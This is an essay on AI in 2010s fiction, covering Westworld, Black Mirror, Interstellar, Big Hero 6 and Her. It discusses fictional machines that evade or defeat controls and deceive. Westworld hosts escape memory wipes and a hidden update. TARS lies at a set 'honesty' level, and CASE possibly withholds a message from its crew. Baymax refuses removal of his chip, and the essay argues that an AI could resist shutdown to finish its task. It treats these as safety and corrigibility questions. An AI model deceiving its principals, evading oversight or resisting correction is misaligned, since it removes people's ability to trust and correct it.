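Bernard, the head programmer, discovers that voice commands can fail when he orders a family of early hosts in a cottage to freeze and the father grabs him by the collar. An emergency stop that works on every new host can still fail on an old one, so Delos needed to test it on both.

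### Did Maeve choose to rebel?

While changing Maeve's traits, the technicians notice that someone has already altered her paranoia and self-preservation. In the last episode of the first season, Bernard reads her code and tells her that her escape is a storyline. Ford (Anthony Hopkins) wrote the storyline, which according to Digital Trends includes all her recent actions. Its next steps are for her to take the train out of the park and infiltrate the mainland.

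Maeve boards the train. Felix has given her a note with the park location of her daughter, a host from an earlier storyline. She sees a mother and child in the carriage and gets off just before the train leaves.

Nolan thinks this is Maeve's first real decision. Kotaku Australia's *Westworld Creators Reveal What Maeve Was Thinking* reports that the crew used a stabilised camera to film hosts who were following their scripts and switched to a handheld one when a host improvised. The switch shows viewers what Nolan intended, but nobody inside the park could have used it to tell a choice from a program. One reader of the article suspected that the makers only wanted people to think the decision was Maeve's.

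When Maeve leaves the train, she departs from the storyline Bernard read, but this doesn't show that she is free of her programming, because a fault in the code could have had the same result. Her love for her daughter also began as a storyline that somebody at Delos wrote. But people don't choose the causes of their love for their children either, so the origin of Maeve's love doesn't settle whether the decision to leave was hers.

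Ford's earlier changes make the question harder. He could make escape probable by raising a host's paranoia and self-preservation, without writing down the steps, much as a trainer can make a dog so fearful that it will bite anyone who comes near, without ordering it to bite a particular man. An inspector who searched Maeve's code only for a written escape plan would miss such changes.

Nolan made a similar distinction in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* when asked about Dolores Abernathy (Evan Rachel Wood), the park's oldest host. Dolores shoots Ford at the end of the season, as Ford had planned. Nolan separated "having your actions dictated and having them understood". He had studied programming in college, and recalled that simple programs either work or don't, while complicated ones become hard to predict. In his view, Dolores chose to shoot Ford, and Ford knew her well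 enough to predict it. Similarly, a parent who leaves biscuits within a child's reach can often predict that the child will take one without having told the child to, though the parent is still partly responsible.

### How the reveries bring back memories

The trouble begins when Ford makes a small software update that adds gestures called reveries to some of the hosts, to make them more lifelike. Semafor explains that these gestures are tied to memories the staff thought they had erased. Psychiatric Times points out that the hosts can store the past with perfect clarity, and that the park had only denied them access to it. In the Semafor article, Nolan also claims that some AI researchers have borrowed from the idea of reveries.

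The update therefore affects what a host can remember as well as how it moves. It produces a gesture by drawing on a memory, and the gesture can then lead the host to recall the rest of what happened. A host that remembers a guest's violence no longer has the same reason to behave as if every day were its first.

In the first episode, the sheriff breaks down in front of guests. Bernard traces the fault to the update but suggests leaving it in the other hosts to help him debug it. That night a bandit with the same update turns on his own gang. Theresa Cullen, the head of quality assurance, has every updated host brought in for checks, and the staff stage a massacre so that guests won't notice. The host who plays Dolores's father has found a guest's photograph of the outside world. He becomes confused and whispers to her, "These violent delights have violent ends," a line from *Romeo and Juliet*.

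The staff put the father and the bandit into storage and clear the rest. When they ask Dolores whether she would hurt a living thing, she says no. The next morning she kills a fly on her neck with a slap. In an earlier scene, the hosts had not reacted when flies crawled over their faces. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016), Joy said that flies were the only creatures in the park that nobody had programmed, and that the slap was a sign of things to come.

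Most of the staff think a cosmetic update has gone wrong, but Ford very probably knows better. In the last episode he tells Bernard that he has been trying to fulfil the vision of his dead partner, Arnold, who believed the hosts could become conscious, and that he needed to give them a way to defend themselves first. If so, the update was meant to produce the side effect, and the staff should have been asking what Ford wanted instead of looking for a mistake.

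The staff test whether the hosts still answer questions correctly, but not whether erased memories stay erased, which is the safeguard the update breaks. They could have given twenty hosts an unusual experience, such as meeting a man in a green hat who sings to them, then wiped their memories and installed the update in ten of them. If the updated hosts later hummed the song and the others didn't, the staff would have known that the wipe was failing. They would have had to run the test away from guests, and the hosts would have had to forget that it was a test. Bernard reasonably wanted to keep studying the update, but he did so while the park was full of guests.

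Even this test might not have protected Delos from Ford, who could have written an update that passed it. Somebody independent would have had to read the code to catch a dishonest author, but nobody at the park had the standing to insist on that.

### The voice in Dolores's head

The first season takes its theory of consciousness from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes. In a 1976 book, Jaynes proposed that people became conscious in the modern sense only about three thousand years ago. Before then, he thought, they had "bicameral", or two-chambered, minds. One half of the brain produced commands, and the other half heard them as the voices of gods and obeyed. Jaynes argued that this system broke down as life became more complicated, and people learned to recognise the voices as their own thoughts. He drew much of his evidence from ancient literature such as the *Iliad*, where gods tell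 the heroes what to do.

Arnold used this theory to design the early hosts, letting them hear their programming as a voice in the hope that their own voice would eventually replace it. Ford tells Bernard that the theory may not explain human minds but could still be a plan for building artificial ones. Several characters search the park for a maze, which the Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes as Arnold's gradual path to awakening for the hosts, with self-consciousness at its centre.

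One of the oldest hosts, a boy modelled on Ford as a child, is an example of the first stage. He kills his pet dog and lies about it. When Ford puts him into a mode where he must answer truthfully, the boy says Arnold's voice told him that the dog was a killer and that it couldn't hurt anything any more if it was dead. Somebody is broadcasting instructions to hosts at the time, and the boy has no way of knowing who is speaking, so anyone with access to that channel can pass for the voice of a god.

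In the last episode of the season, "The Bicameral Mind", Dolores imagines a conversation with Arnold and realises that she has been talking to herself. The scene presents this as the moment she becomes conscious.

Jaynes's theory is a weak basis for that conclusion. Ancient poems are poor evidence of what their readers' minds were like, since a poet can have a god give orders without anybody literally hearing voices. Even if the theory is right, it explains how a mind comes to treat a voice as its own, and a program could do that by changing a label from "Arnold" to "me", whether or not it felt anything.

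Dolores was able to kill decades before the conversation in which she discovers her own voice, so her awakening doesn't explain that ability either. Arnold had merged her with Wyatt, a violent character, and had her shoot the other hosts, then him and finally herself, to try to stop the park from opening. A security team that watched only for signs of consciousness would have missed this danger.

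### How Rehoboam's predictions come true

By the start of the third season (2020), Dolores has escaped from the park. Outside, she discovers Rehoboam, a supercomputer that belongs to the company Incite. Rehoboam's co-creator, Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel), secretly controls it. Like Samaritan in *Person of Interest*, Rehoboam manages a whole society, but most people know it only as a system that matches workers to jobs. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* notes that the biblical King Rehoboam treated the northern tribes so harshly that they rebelled.

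Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul), a former soldier, can't get any job better than construction work. Dolores shows him that this is because Rehoboam, which has built a model of every living person, predicts he will kill himself in ten to twelve years. Elite Daily quotes his file: "Marriage not recommended. Children not approved." MEAWW's *'Westworld' Season 3 Episode 3* explains that companies won't hire a man who might kill himself, and that being unable to find work may help drive him to it. According to CBR, the same process gives children with good forecasts opportunities that help them succeed.

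Suppose that 2% of people like Caleb would kill themselves within ten years if they had decent jobs, and 8% if they didn't. Suppose also that employers reject anyone whose forecast risk is above 5%. If *r*(*f*) is the risk that results when everyone acts on a forecast *f*, the forecast is correct when *r*(*f*) = *f*.

If Rehoboam forecasts an 8% risk of death, employers turn these men away and the risk becomes 8%. If it forecasts 2%, employers hire them and the risk becomes 2%. Employers who checked Rehoboam's record would find it accurate in either case, but among a thousand men the first forecast leads to 80 deaths and the second to 20. To measure the forecasts' effect, employers would have to hire some applicants at random, whatever their forecasts, and see how many lived.

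Serac sends people Rehoboam can't predict, whom he calls outliers, to a secret facility for treatment that alters their personalities. Caleb was one of them, and the staff erased his memory of the treatment. Removing outliers raises the system's accuracy rate without making it any better at predicting people. If Rehoboam is right about 950 people in a thousand and Serac removes the other 50 from society, it is right about everyone left.

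Serac's defence is that humanity will destroy itself within a few generations without guidance. If he is right, some of this harm might be worth accepting. But his evidence is another of Rehoboam's forecasts, and nobody can test what people would do without the system while it is running their lives. When Dolores sends everyone their own file, riots follow. The riots are only weak support for Serac, because Dolores funded and directed some of the violence to cover her attack on Rehoboam. In the last episode, Caleb is given control of the machine and switches it off.

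*Deus Ex* (2020), a long and mostly hostile review of the season, found several gaps in the premise. If forecasts decide careers, successful people should have only favorable forecasts in their files. Yet a psychiatrist's file lists her as likely to abuse prescription drugs and sleep with her patients, and nobody asks how she got into medical school. The reviewer also wondered why a world run by one machine for the good of humanity still has wars and so much inequality.

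The same review describes a scene in which Serac identifies a copy of the Delos executive Charlotte Hale as a host because she recorded a message for her son during a crisis, something Rehoboam predicted the real Charlotte would never do. But viewers have already seen the real Charlotte do almost exactly that. Serac reaches the right answer from a false prediction, and because the answer is right, he has no reason to check the prediction.

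### Is the series about AI safety at all?

Many critics read *Westworld* mainly as a story about oppression. *Deus Ex* argues that the hosts differ from humans chiefly because capitalism has classed them as disposable. The Mary Sue's reviewers enjoyed Maeve's scene with the technicians because she calls the two men pimps who have been living off her work. *These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends*, a master's thesis by Donnerborg and Vukotic (2019), uses theories of identity to study Dolores, Maeve and Bernard as people with selves. In *Art of Darkness*, an interview with Nolan and Joy, Farmer describes the hosts as behaving like "lifelong victims of abuse".

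On this reading, the hosts' escape is a good outcome, and the controls in the table above are instruments of slavery. This is a strong objection to treating the series as a warning about AI. The hosts turn on humans because humans have tortured them for decades, and people treated that way would have good reason to turn on their captors too. If the hosts had been treated well, they might never have rebelled, whereas Russell's factory software would drain the river regardless of how its owner treated it.

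An incomplete memory wipe or an unguarded control panel would have caused Delos the same trouble even if its hosts felt nothing. But whether anyone should want the controls repaired depends on whether the hosts are people. A technician who restores Maeve's loyalty is doing something terrible to her if she is a person and fixing a dangerous machine if she isn't, and he has no reliable way to find out which.

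Nolan and Joy supported both readings. They told TVLine in 2016 that they wanted to tell the story of "the origin of a new species", and Drama Quarterly's *Shades of grey* lists free will among the themes that drew them to the show. But in 2018 they also linked the show's popularity to public anxiety about AI (WBUR, *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*). They started the third season from the data that people already leave behind through phones and social media, and Nolan asked what another thirty years of that would lead to. In a 2024 interview quoted by Semafor, he said he was afraid of people misusing AI or being misled by it, and "not afraid of Evan Rachel Wood as a robot".

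The fourth season (2022) makes it harder to see the hosts only as victims. The host copy of Charlotte builds what The A.V. Club's *Westworld unloads an ambitious season 4 finale* calls a Westworld park in reverse, with hosts in control of humans. Although she began as a copy of Dolores and shares Dolores's memories of the park, she puts people on loops.

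## Which Black Mirror episodes became reference points, and for what?

Charlie Brooker created *Black Mirror*, a British series that began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Each episode is a separate story, usually about one invented technology, so people can cite an episode for a single idea without explaining the rest of the series. Many of the show's artificial minds are based on a real person, either as an imitation built from the person's messages or as a copy of the person's whole mind, whereas the hosts in *Westworld* have pasts that a company wrote and can edit.

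### "Be Right Back" and griefbots

In "Be Right Back" (2013), Ash (Domhnall Gleeson) dies in a car accident the day after he and his girlfriend, Martha (Hayley Atwell), move to the country. A friend signs Martha up for a service that imitates the dead by learning from their social media posts and other online communications. Martha is furious, but she tries it when she finds out she is pregnant. She first exchanges messages with the imitation, then uploads videos and photos and talks to it on the phone. Finally she activates an android that looks almost exactly like Ash.

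The android disappoints her because it lacks Ash's faults. One likely reason it lacks them is the material it learned from. Suppose Ash was cheerful on 70 days out of 100 and sulky on the other 30, and posted once on 80% of the cheerful days but only 10% of the sulky ones. The service would have 56 cheerful posts and 3 sulky ones, so the imitation would be sulky about 5% of the time instead of 30%.

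The android is also too obedient. Obedience would be a virtue in most robots, but Martha wanted her boyfriend, Ash, back. One night she orders it to leave and is annoyed when it goes, because Ash would have argued. She later takes it to a cliff and tells it to jump, and it starts to obey. When she complains that Ash wouldn't have done that, it begs for its life. The begging is poor evidence that the android is afraid, since it begins only after she has told it how Ash would behave. Years later she keeps it in the attic, where her daughter can visit it at weekends.

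In May 2016, about three years after "Be Right Back" aired, Eugenia Kuyda, the co-founder of the software company Luka, released a chatbot that imitated her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. She made it from his text messages. She had watched the episode after his death and wondered whether such a program helped people let go by making them feel everything, or whether it was "just having a dead person in your attic". Kuyda later founded Replika, a chatbot service that the episode partly inspired.

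In June 2022 Amazon demonstrated a planned feature that would let Alexa, its assistant, imitate a voice from about a minute of audio, and suggested using it to recreate the voices of dead relatives. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, compared this to the episode. He could see why people would be tempted, but he worried that they would confuse the machine with the person, that the dead had not consented, and that nobody knew who would own the recordings.

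*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) cites "Be Right Back" as an example of speculative fiction that quickly became a real possibility. It describes real cases, including Mazurenko's chatbot and Joshua Barbeau's conversations with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after she died. It calls Barbeau's experience a cautionary tale for the industry because the tools had developed faster than any ethical rules for them.

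The episode is a poor guide to some newer proposals. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Morris and Brubaker point out that many griefbots only repeat material they were trained on. A generative ghost, as they define it, always produces new remarks in character and may also carry out complex tasks with little supervision. People could create their own ghosts as part of planning for death, or use one as a clone while they are still alive. Ash never had this choice, and his lack of consent is a good objection to Martha's service, but it does not apply to a service that a dying person has set up for himself.

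Brooker also dropped a moment in which Martha runs out of credit and has to top up her account. Without it, the finished episode doesn't raise the concern that a company that charges for griefbot conversations has a reason to keep the bereaved talking.

For years there was little research on how people use these products. In March 2026, *Remember You*, which asks how users' memories of the dead change as they talk to such a chatbot, noted a lack of detailed research on users' experience. Two months later, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* reported no earlier user studies of hands-on experience with generative ghosts. Some recent studies that refer to the episode suggest that griefbots can help people understand their relationship with the person who died, but only in favourable circumstances; Martha's story can't show how common those circumstances are.

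### Digital copies that may suffer

The digital copies of people in *Black Mirror* are usually controlled by whoever owns the hardware, unlike Will Caster in *Transcendence*, who becomes dangerously powerful after he is uploaded. In "White Christmas" (2014), Greta (Oona Chaplin) has a digital copy of herself, called a cookie, made to run her house, but the copy refuses. Matt (Jon Hamm), whose job is training cookies, makes it experience six months in a few seconds, and it gives in. Brooker had started with a comic idea about somebody who puts a consciousness into a toaster, which then falls in love with them. He later realised this would be a nightmare rather than a love story.

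At the end of the episode, Joe (Rafe Spall), who has been talking to Matt in a remote cabin, turns out to be a copy of a murder suspect. The cabin is inside a cookie, and Matt has been sent in to get a confession. After the copy confesses, an officer sets it to experience a thousand years every minute and leaves a Christmas song playing on repeat.

Later episodes use similar technology for different purposes:

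| Episode | Who the copies are | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| "San Junipero" (2016) | Old and dying people who want to go on living | They can be young again in a simulated beach town |
| "USS Callister" (2017) | Colleagues of Robert Daly, a game designer | He torments them in a private version of his game |
| "Black Museum" (2017) | Carrie, a woman in a coma | Her mind ends up in a toy monkey that can say only two phrases |
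| "Black Museum" (2017) | Clayton Leigh, a prisoner on death row | Museum visitors pull a lever to electrocute him |

In April 2025 the series returned to the subject with episodes including the sequel "USS Callister: Into Infinity" and "Hotel Reverie", in which an actress performs with AI versions of film characters.

"San Junipero" is the main reason not to treat the series as an argument against digital copies. Its two lovers, Yorkie and Kelly, get a future together that would have been impossible in their own bodies. A ban on copying minds would have prevented the suffering of Greta's copy in "White Christmas", but it would also have denied Yorkie and Kelly that future.

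Researchers who worry about digital suffering have used "White Christmas" to introduce it. Max Daniel begins *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* with the story of Greta's copy. An s-risk is a risk of severe, involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale. To explain the idea, he asks his audience to imagine that the copy's solitary confinement lasts for the rest of its life, and that a large population of such copies across the universe suffers the same thing. He says this exact scenario is very unlikely, but a broad range of others could be as bad or worse.

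Daniel doesn't think the danger depends on anyone being cruel. Suffering could be a by-product of a conflict, or of a superintelligent system that runs conscious simulations to reach some unrelated goal. People might also create beings that can suffer but can't communicate well enough for anyone to notice. Greta's copy fits this argument better than Joe's, because Matt hurts it to make a product work, while the officer seems to want revenge. Carrie in "Black Museum" fits even better, because she can tell her son only that the monkey loves him and that it needs a hug.

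Whether any of this matters morally depends on whether the copies are conscious. In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated people to see how they react. He writes that this would be "morally horrific" if they are conscious and suffer, but that it might be acceptable if they aren't. He argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and therefore the same moral status. He asks anyone who thinks simulated lives count for less because they are not part of the ordinary physical world to suppose that we are in a simulation ourselves, and to consider whether our simulators would then be justified in killing five of us to save one of them.

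*Mind Crimes*, on the design blog Sci-fi Interfaces, makes a similar point about the characters in "White Christmas". It notes that the police clearly know the copies are aware, so they must have told themselves that "it's just code". People who hurt a person could equally tell themselves that their victim was only atoms.

Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to every copy in the series. Greta's cookie is supposed to reproduce her mind, whereas Ash's imitation reproduces the way he wrote and spoke, which a program might do without anything like his brain. The episodes also make it easier to judge whether a copy is conscious than it would be in real life. Viewers see Greta's copy as a frightened woman in a white room, played by the same actress, so they hardly have to wonder. An engineer would see only the device's output, and a good imitation might plead just as convincingly as Greta's copy.

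### A thousand years a minute

Mogensen, Saad and Butlin explain that electronic circuits are far faster than nerve cells, so a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. They also cite Saad and Bradley's suggestion that digital suffering could soon exceed all the suffering that living things have experienced in Earth's history.

The setting at the end of "White Christmas" shows how this could happen. Let *n* be the number of copies, *r* the number of years each one experiences per year of ordinary time, and *t* the number of ordinary years they run. The total experience, in years, is

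*E* = *n* × *r* × *t*.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so at a thousand years a minute *r* is 525.6 million. For Joe's copy, this means:

| Time in the police station | Time for the copy |
|---|---|
| One second | About 17 years |
| One minute | 1,000 years |
| One hour | 60,000 years |
| One day | 1.44 million years |

Eight billion people together experience eight billion years in each calendar year, and sixteen cookies at the officer's setting would experience more. If 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 30 years each, they have experienced three trillion years in total, which a thousand cookies would exceed in less than six years. This supports Saad and Bradley's suggestion for human experience, but they also meant animals, whose total would be much larger.

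"Black Museum" increases the number of copies (*n*) instead of the speed at which they run (*r*). Each visitor who electrocutes Clayton takes home a souvenir containing another copy of him in agony. If the museum sold 100 souvenirs a day for a year, 36,500 copies would be suffering at normal speed. Joe's single copy would experience as much time in about 37 minutes as all of them together would in a year.

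The speed at which the copied mind runs in "White Christmas" is probably far beyond any small device. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so an equally efficient copy running 525.6 million times faster would need about 10.5 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors. But even at ordinary speed, making a copy suffer would be cheap, because a year at 20 watts takes 175 kilowatt-hours, which costs about £44 at 25 pence each, and no one would have to be present.

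These totals count years of experience without measuring how bad those years are. A mind might stop suffering in any recognisable way long before a thousand years passed. Clayton's hologram, for example, ends up in a vegetative state after visitors abuse it for long enough.

### Hijacked bees and robot dogs

Two other episodes are about machines that kill people, but the machines go wrong for different reasons. In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), the British government uses tiny flying robots to pollinate plants because bees are nearly extinct. Garrett Scholes, who worked on the robots, hijacks them and starts an online game in which people use the hashtag #DeathTo to name someone they hate. Every day, the robots kill the person with the most mentions.

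The robots can find their victims by recognising faces, because the government agreed to fund them only if it could also use them for surveillance. Scholes would have found it much harder to turn them into assassins if they could recognise only flowers. His real targets are the people who used the hashtag. The detective on the case, Karin Parke, suspects that he wants the authorities to shut the system down, but another official does it anyway. The shutdown sets off an attack on all 387,036 people who used the hashtag.

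The robots never develop a goal of their own, so better alignment would not have helped. Better security or leaving out the surveillance might have helped. The episode also shows that an off switch protects people only if the attacker hasn't tampered with it.

In "Metalhead" (2017), three people break into a warehouse for a box that, the ending reveals, contains teddy bears. A four-legged robot, called a dog, kills two of the group and hunts the third, Bella (Maxine Peake), across the countryside. She climbs a tree and throws sweets at it until its battery runs down, but it recharges at sunrise and finds her again. The episode doesn't explain who made the dogs or why society has collapsed. Its director, David Slade, said the episode's makers imagined that somebody had deployed the dogs in a war.

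Critics connected "Metalhead" to real weapons. Ryan Monty of Cultfix called it a "pressing statement" on autonomous AI and drone warfare, and Ed Cumming of The Telegraph asked how anyone could limit the ruthlessness of a robot guard dog. Ryan Lambie doubted that the dogs were AI, because they seemed to follow cold, pre-programmed logic. But a weapon doesn't need intelligence to be indiscriminate. Many countries have banned landmines partly because they can't tell a soldier from a child, and the dog likewise attacks people who only want a box of toys.

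The comparison with robot dogs is natural, because Brooker got the idea from videos of Boston Dynamics machines such as BigDog, which the US Defense Department's research agency helped to fund. He found it "creepy" that they looked helpless when somebody knocked them over. By 2024 armed forces were using robot dogs for various purposes.

But a robot's shape doesn't show who decides when it attacks. In Brooker's first script, a man operated the dog from his home and left the controls to give his children a bath. Brooker cut him to keep the story simple. The dog could have looked the same on screen in both versions, but only the finished episode is about an autonomous weapon. Someone who sees a real robot dog and thinks of "Metalhead" still has to find out whether a person is controlling it.

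### "Like *Black Mirror*"

Brooker has long maintained that the series is about what people do with technology, not about technology being bad. According to the headline of Lauren Duca's January 2015 HuffPost article about him, technology isn't what viewers should fear. The reading list for *Black Mirror and Philosophy* (2019) takes a similar approach, listing for each episode a technology "on trial" and a "magnified human foible", such as the desire for revenge.

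This description fits most of the episodes above. Matt, Daly, Scholes and the museum's visitors all choose to hurt someone, and their machines let them do it more easily or on a larger scale. "Metalhead" fits less well because Brooker removed the dog's only operator. The series is therefore more useful for discussing misuse than for explaining Russell's worry that a system could do harm nobody wants.

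The title *Black Mirror* has also become a label for a type of story. *Gnirut* (2018), a paper about a reversed Turing test in which a human tries to convince an AI judge that he is artificial, calls its scenario "our Black Mirror episode". USC Libraries' *AI & Society* series uses *Black Mirror* "as a lens" for examining risks and badly designed incentives. Both uses are reasonable, because the name gives readers an idea of what story to expect or a place to start.

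The label does more harm when it replaces an argument. If someone says a new product is "like *Black Mirror*", listeners learn that the speaker finds it disturbing, but not what will go wrong, how likely it is or who could prevent it. One of Kuyda's friends thought she had "failed to learn the lesson of the Black Mirror episode", but Kuyda herself had seen two possible lessons in it, and critics disagreed about whether its ending resolved anything. A single episode can also stand for several worries. In *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, the chapter on "White Christmas" is about whether people should be able to block each other in real life, as Joe's fiancée blocks him, not about the copies.

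Leaver's objections to Amazon's voice feature show a better way to use the comparison. He mentioned "Be Right Back" but also specified a concern, which Amazon could have addressed by asking people for permission before they died. Saying only that the feature was like *Black Mirror* would have given Amazon nothing specific to address.

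## What made some machines of the decade trustworthy?

Some machines in the decade's films never turn on the people who rely on them. In *Interstellar* (2014), the robot TARS falls into a black hole to collect data that could save humanity. Baymax, the healthcare robot in *Big Hero 6* (2014), refuses to help his owner kill a man. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), outgrows and leaves the man who loves her, but wishes him no harm. The astronauts can adjust TARS's settings, and a chip makes Baymax look after people, while Samantha stays kind without either kind of control.

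### TARS's honesty setting

In *Interstellar*, crops are failing all over the world. NASA sends a former pilot, Cooper (Matthew McConaughey), the scientist Amelia Brand (Anne Hathaway) and two colleagues through a wormhole to find a new home for humanity. Two former military robots, TARS and its quieter twin, CASE, go with them. In *Q&A*, an Associated Press interview about the robots (Lang, 2014), Jonathan Nolan, who wrote the film with his brother Christopher, said the robots' designers wanted them to put people at ease on long missions and so gave them "a sense of humor and variable levels of honesty".

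According to TV Tropes, TARS's settings for traits such as honesty run from 1 to 100%. TARS tells Cooper that its honesty setting is 90%. According to Montages Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s Interstellar, plan B* (2017), TARS explains that telling "emotional beings" the whole truth can be tactless and even unsafe. Cooper agrees and teasingly adopts the same setting for talking to Amelia.

TARS's humour setting is 75%, according to the quotation site Inspirational Movie Quotes. The robot jokes about keeping the crew as slaves for its robot colony, and offers to turn on a light when it is joking. Christopher Nolan told WLRN (2014) that another joke, about blowing somebody out of the airlock, was meant as a reference to HAL.

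TARS's airlock joke in *Interstellar* works because viewers half expect the robot to carry out the threat. Jonathan Nolan told Semafor that the audience is "waiting for it to go bad and blow the crew out of the hatch". He wrote against that expectation by making the robots "the best of us, loyal, brave, consistent, smart".

An honesty setting of 90% doesn't specify which subjects TARS might lie about. If TARS tells the truth nine times out of ten on every subject, and Cooper needs six correct readings to land safely, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. At 95%, the chance is only 74%. But if TARS always tells the truth about the ship and lies only to spare people's feelings, Cooper can rely on all six readings at either setting.

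Kind lies can also do a lot of damage in this story. Amelia's father, Professor Brand, has everyone working on a plan to evacuate Earth, although he knows it depends on an equation he can't solve. Dr Mann, an astronaut who went ahead of the others, explains that people would not have worked together to save the species if they had known they would die themselves. Brand therefore had much the same reason for lying as TARS, that the truth isn't safe with emotional beings. Montages Magazine points out that his lie also helped to save humanity, because Cooper would never have gone into space without it.

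According to the magazine, CASE may have done something similar. A message from Earth exposing Brand's lie reaches the crew only after they have landed on Mann's planet, and CASE may have held it back so that they would explore the planet first. If so, CASE decided what the crew could know before they made a choice that affected everyone alive, which is far more serious than a white lie.

Mann has faked the data that made his planet look habitable, because he wanted somebody to rescue him. When TARS offers to look at Mann's dismantled robot, KIPP, Mann says it needs "a human touch". According to Dirks's *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, Mann has booby-trapped KIPP to protect his secret, and the trap kills one of the crew. The crew would have been safer trusting TARS rather than Mann, which reverses the situation in *2001*.

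Cooper then deceives Amelia for her own good. Near the black hole he detaches his craft without warning her, so that she can reach the last planet. At the end of the film he raises TARS's honesty setting, but only to 95%.

Christopher Nolan told Lang that the robots in *Interstellar* follow orders perfectly and that a robot can't have a survival instinct. But the argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on instinct. TARS could still have a reason to resist being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its task. Its fall into the black hole doesn't show that it would accept being switched off, because collecting the data there is its task. An order from Cooper to shut down with the mission unfinished would have been a harder test.

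### Baymax's healthcare chip

Tadashi Hamada builds Baymax to look after people. Disney's page for the film *Big Hero 6* describes caring as "what he was designed to do". When Tadashi dies in an explosion, his younger brother, Hiro, wants to catch the masked man he blames, and builds armour for Baymax and a second chip full of fighting moves. Kinolab's *Big Hero 6 (2014)* notes that Baymax worries these go against his purpose but learns karate for Hiro anyway.

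With both chips installed, Baymax knows how to fight, but the healthcare chip stops him from attacking the masked man, according to the fan-written encyclopaedia BreezeWiki. Hiro then learns that the man is Callaghan, whom Tadashi died trying to rescue. In Disney Wiki's account, Hiro pulls out the healthcare chip despite Baymax's objections and orders him to kill Callaghan. Baymax goes on a rampage until Hiro's friends put the chip back.

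In *Big Hero 6*, Baymax's healthcare chip protected everyone until Hiro, the owner it was restraining, removed it. Baymax had seen that this was wrong, but he objected without resisting. The safeguards in *Westworld* have the same weakness, since Maeve only has to frighten two technicians to get her loyalty lowered.

When Hiro later tries to take the chip out again, Baymax refuses to let him. According to BreezeWiki, Baymax remembers what he learns from every chip, so he may be refusing because he remembers the rampage. The refusal makes him much safer around an angry owner, but it also means Hiro no longer has full control over him, which could be dangerous if the chip were faulty.

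If a misplaced decimal point on Baymax's chip made him give children ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, somebody would have to remove the chip to correct it. If he refused every removal, he would go on poisoning children while trying to heal them. A corrigible Baymax would allow the repair, but if he let anyone remove the chip for any reason, Hiro could turn him into a weapon again.

Baymax could try to judge why someone wants the chip, but people can lie about their reasons, and a faulty chip might affect his judgement. A rule requiring two people to agree would work better, because Hiro's friends would never have agreed to the first removal. Tadashi could also have designed Baymax to stop moving whenever the healthcare chip was missing. Anyone could then have taken it out for repair, but when Hiro removed it, Baymax would have stopped moving instead of trying to kill. Baymax would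 then never have needed to be able to refuse its removal.

### Why Samantha leaves

Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix), a lonely writer in a near-future Los Angeles, falls in love with Samantha (voiced by Scarlett Johansson). According to *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* (2024), her makers designed her to meet all his emotional and intellectual needs. She adapts to him at first, but she keeps learning until he can no longer give her enough, and she leaves.

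*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a critique of *Her* by the scholar Sutko. It describes the ideal assistant as "helpful but not willful, smart but not overly so", as well as replaceable, customisable and available. Samantha begins close to this ideal, but by the end she has a will of her own, is far cleverer than Theodore and is no longer available. Sutko wants designers to consider consent and respect in how AI addresses people and how people must address it. By that standard, Samantha's departure is a good sign, because if she had been unable to leave, Theodore couldn't have known that she was staying willingly.

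Samantha's departure is less reassuring from a safety perspective. She becomes much more capable than the people around her, and they are safe because she happens to want nothing that would hurt them. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand. Leaving can also do harm without malice. Theodore loses someone he loves, but a hospital that relied on Samantha to schedule its operations would have had an emergency.

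### Control, refusal and growth

| | TARS | Baymax | Samantha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the machine? | Cooper, through its settings | At first anyone who can reach his chips, later only someone he allows | She changes herself as she learns |
| Can it refuse? | It can object, but it follows orders | He objects the first time and refuses the second | Yes, and she leaves |
| Does its goodness survive growth? | It hardly changes, so nobody finds out | Yes, while the healthcare chip is in place | Her goodwill does, but not her wish to stay |

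TARS is the easiest to correct, so its good behaviour depends a lot on who controls the settings. Mann took KIPP apart to hide his secret, but if KIPP had an honesty setting like TARS's, Mann might only have needed to lower that setting. Strange Horizons notes that TARS has no agenda. This makes it pleasant company, but a robot with no agenda would serve Mann as readily as Cooper.

Samantha has the opposite problem. Nobody could misuse her by changing a setting, but nobody could have corrected her if she had grown in a worse direction. Baymax falls between the two. BreezeWiki says his compassion grew stronger as he developed his own personality. This growth was modest, though. He learned karate and got to know a few people, but didn't become cleverer than everyone around him.

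### Does an honesty dial assume the hard part?

An engineer could object that an honesty dial is easy to imagine only because the writers skipped the hard part. To build one, TARS's makers would have had to find out what it believed, compare this with what it said, and make sure the setting controlled any difference. Asking TARS wouldn't help, since a dishonest robot could also claim to be 90% honest. Similarly, viewers have to accept that Tadashi has turned caring into a program on Baymax's chip, and *Her* doesn't explain why Samantha stays kind as she changes.

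The films may not be good evidence that such machines are possible, but they can still give engineers useful aims. TARS admits that it isn't always honest and explains why, so Cooper can allow for it. Its joke light, which would show people when not to take a remark literally, would be much easier to build than an honesty dial. Baymax's healthcare chip overrides his fighting chip, so a new skill doesn't replace his original purpose.

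Researchers have tried to turn stories into rules for real robots. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall moments from 824 films, series, novels and science books in which a machine made an important decision. The model then wrote alternative decisions, along with rules that would have prevented the bad ones. People voted on which decisions were acceptable. The fictional machines chose acceptably only 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a current model and 95.8% for that model when given a set of the new rules.

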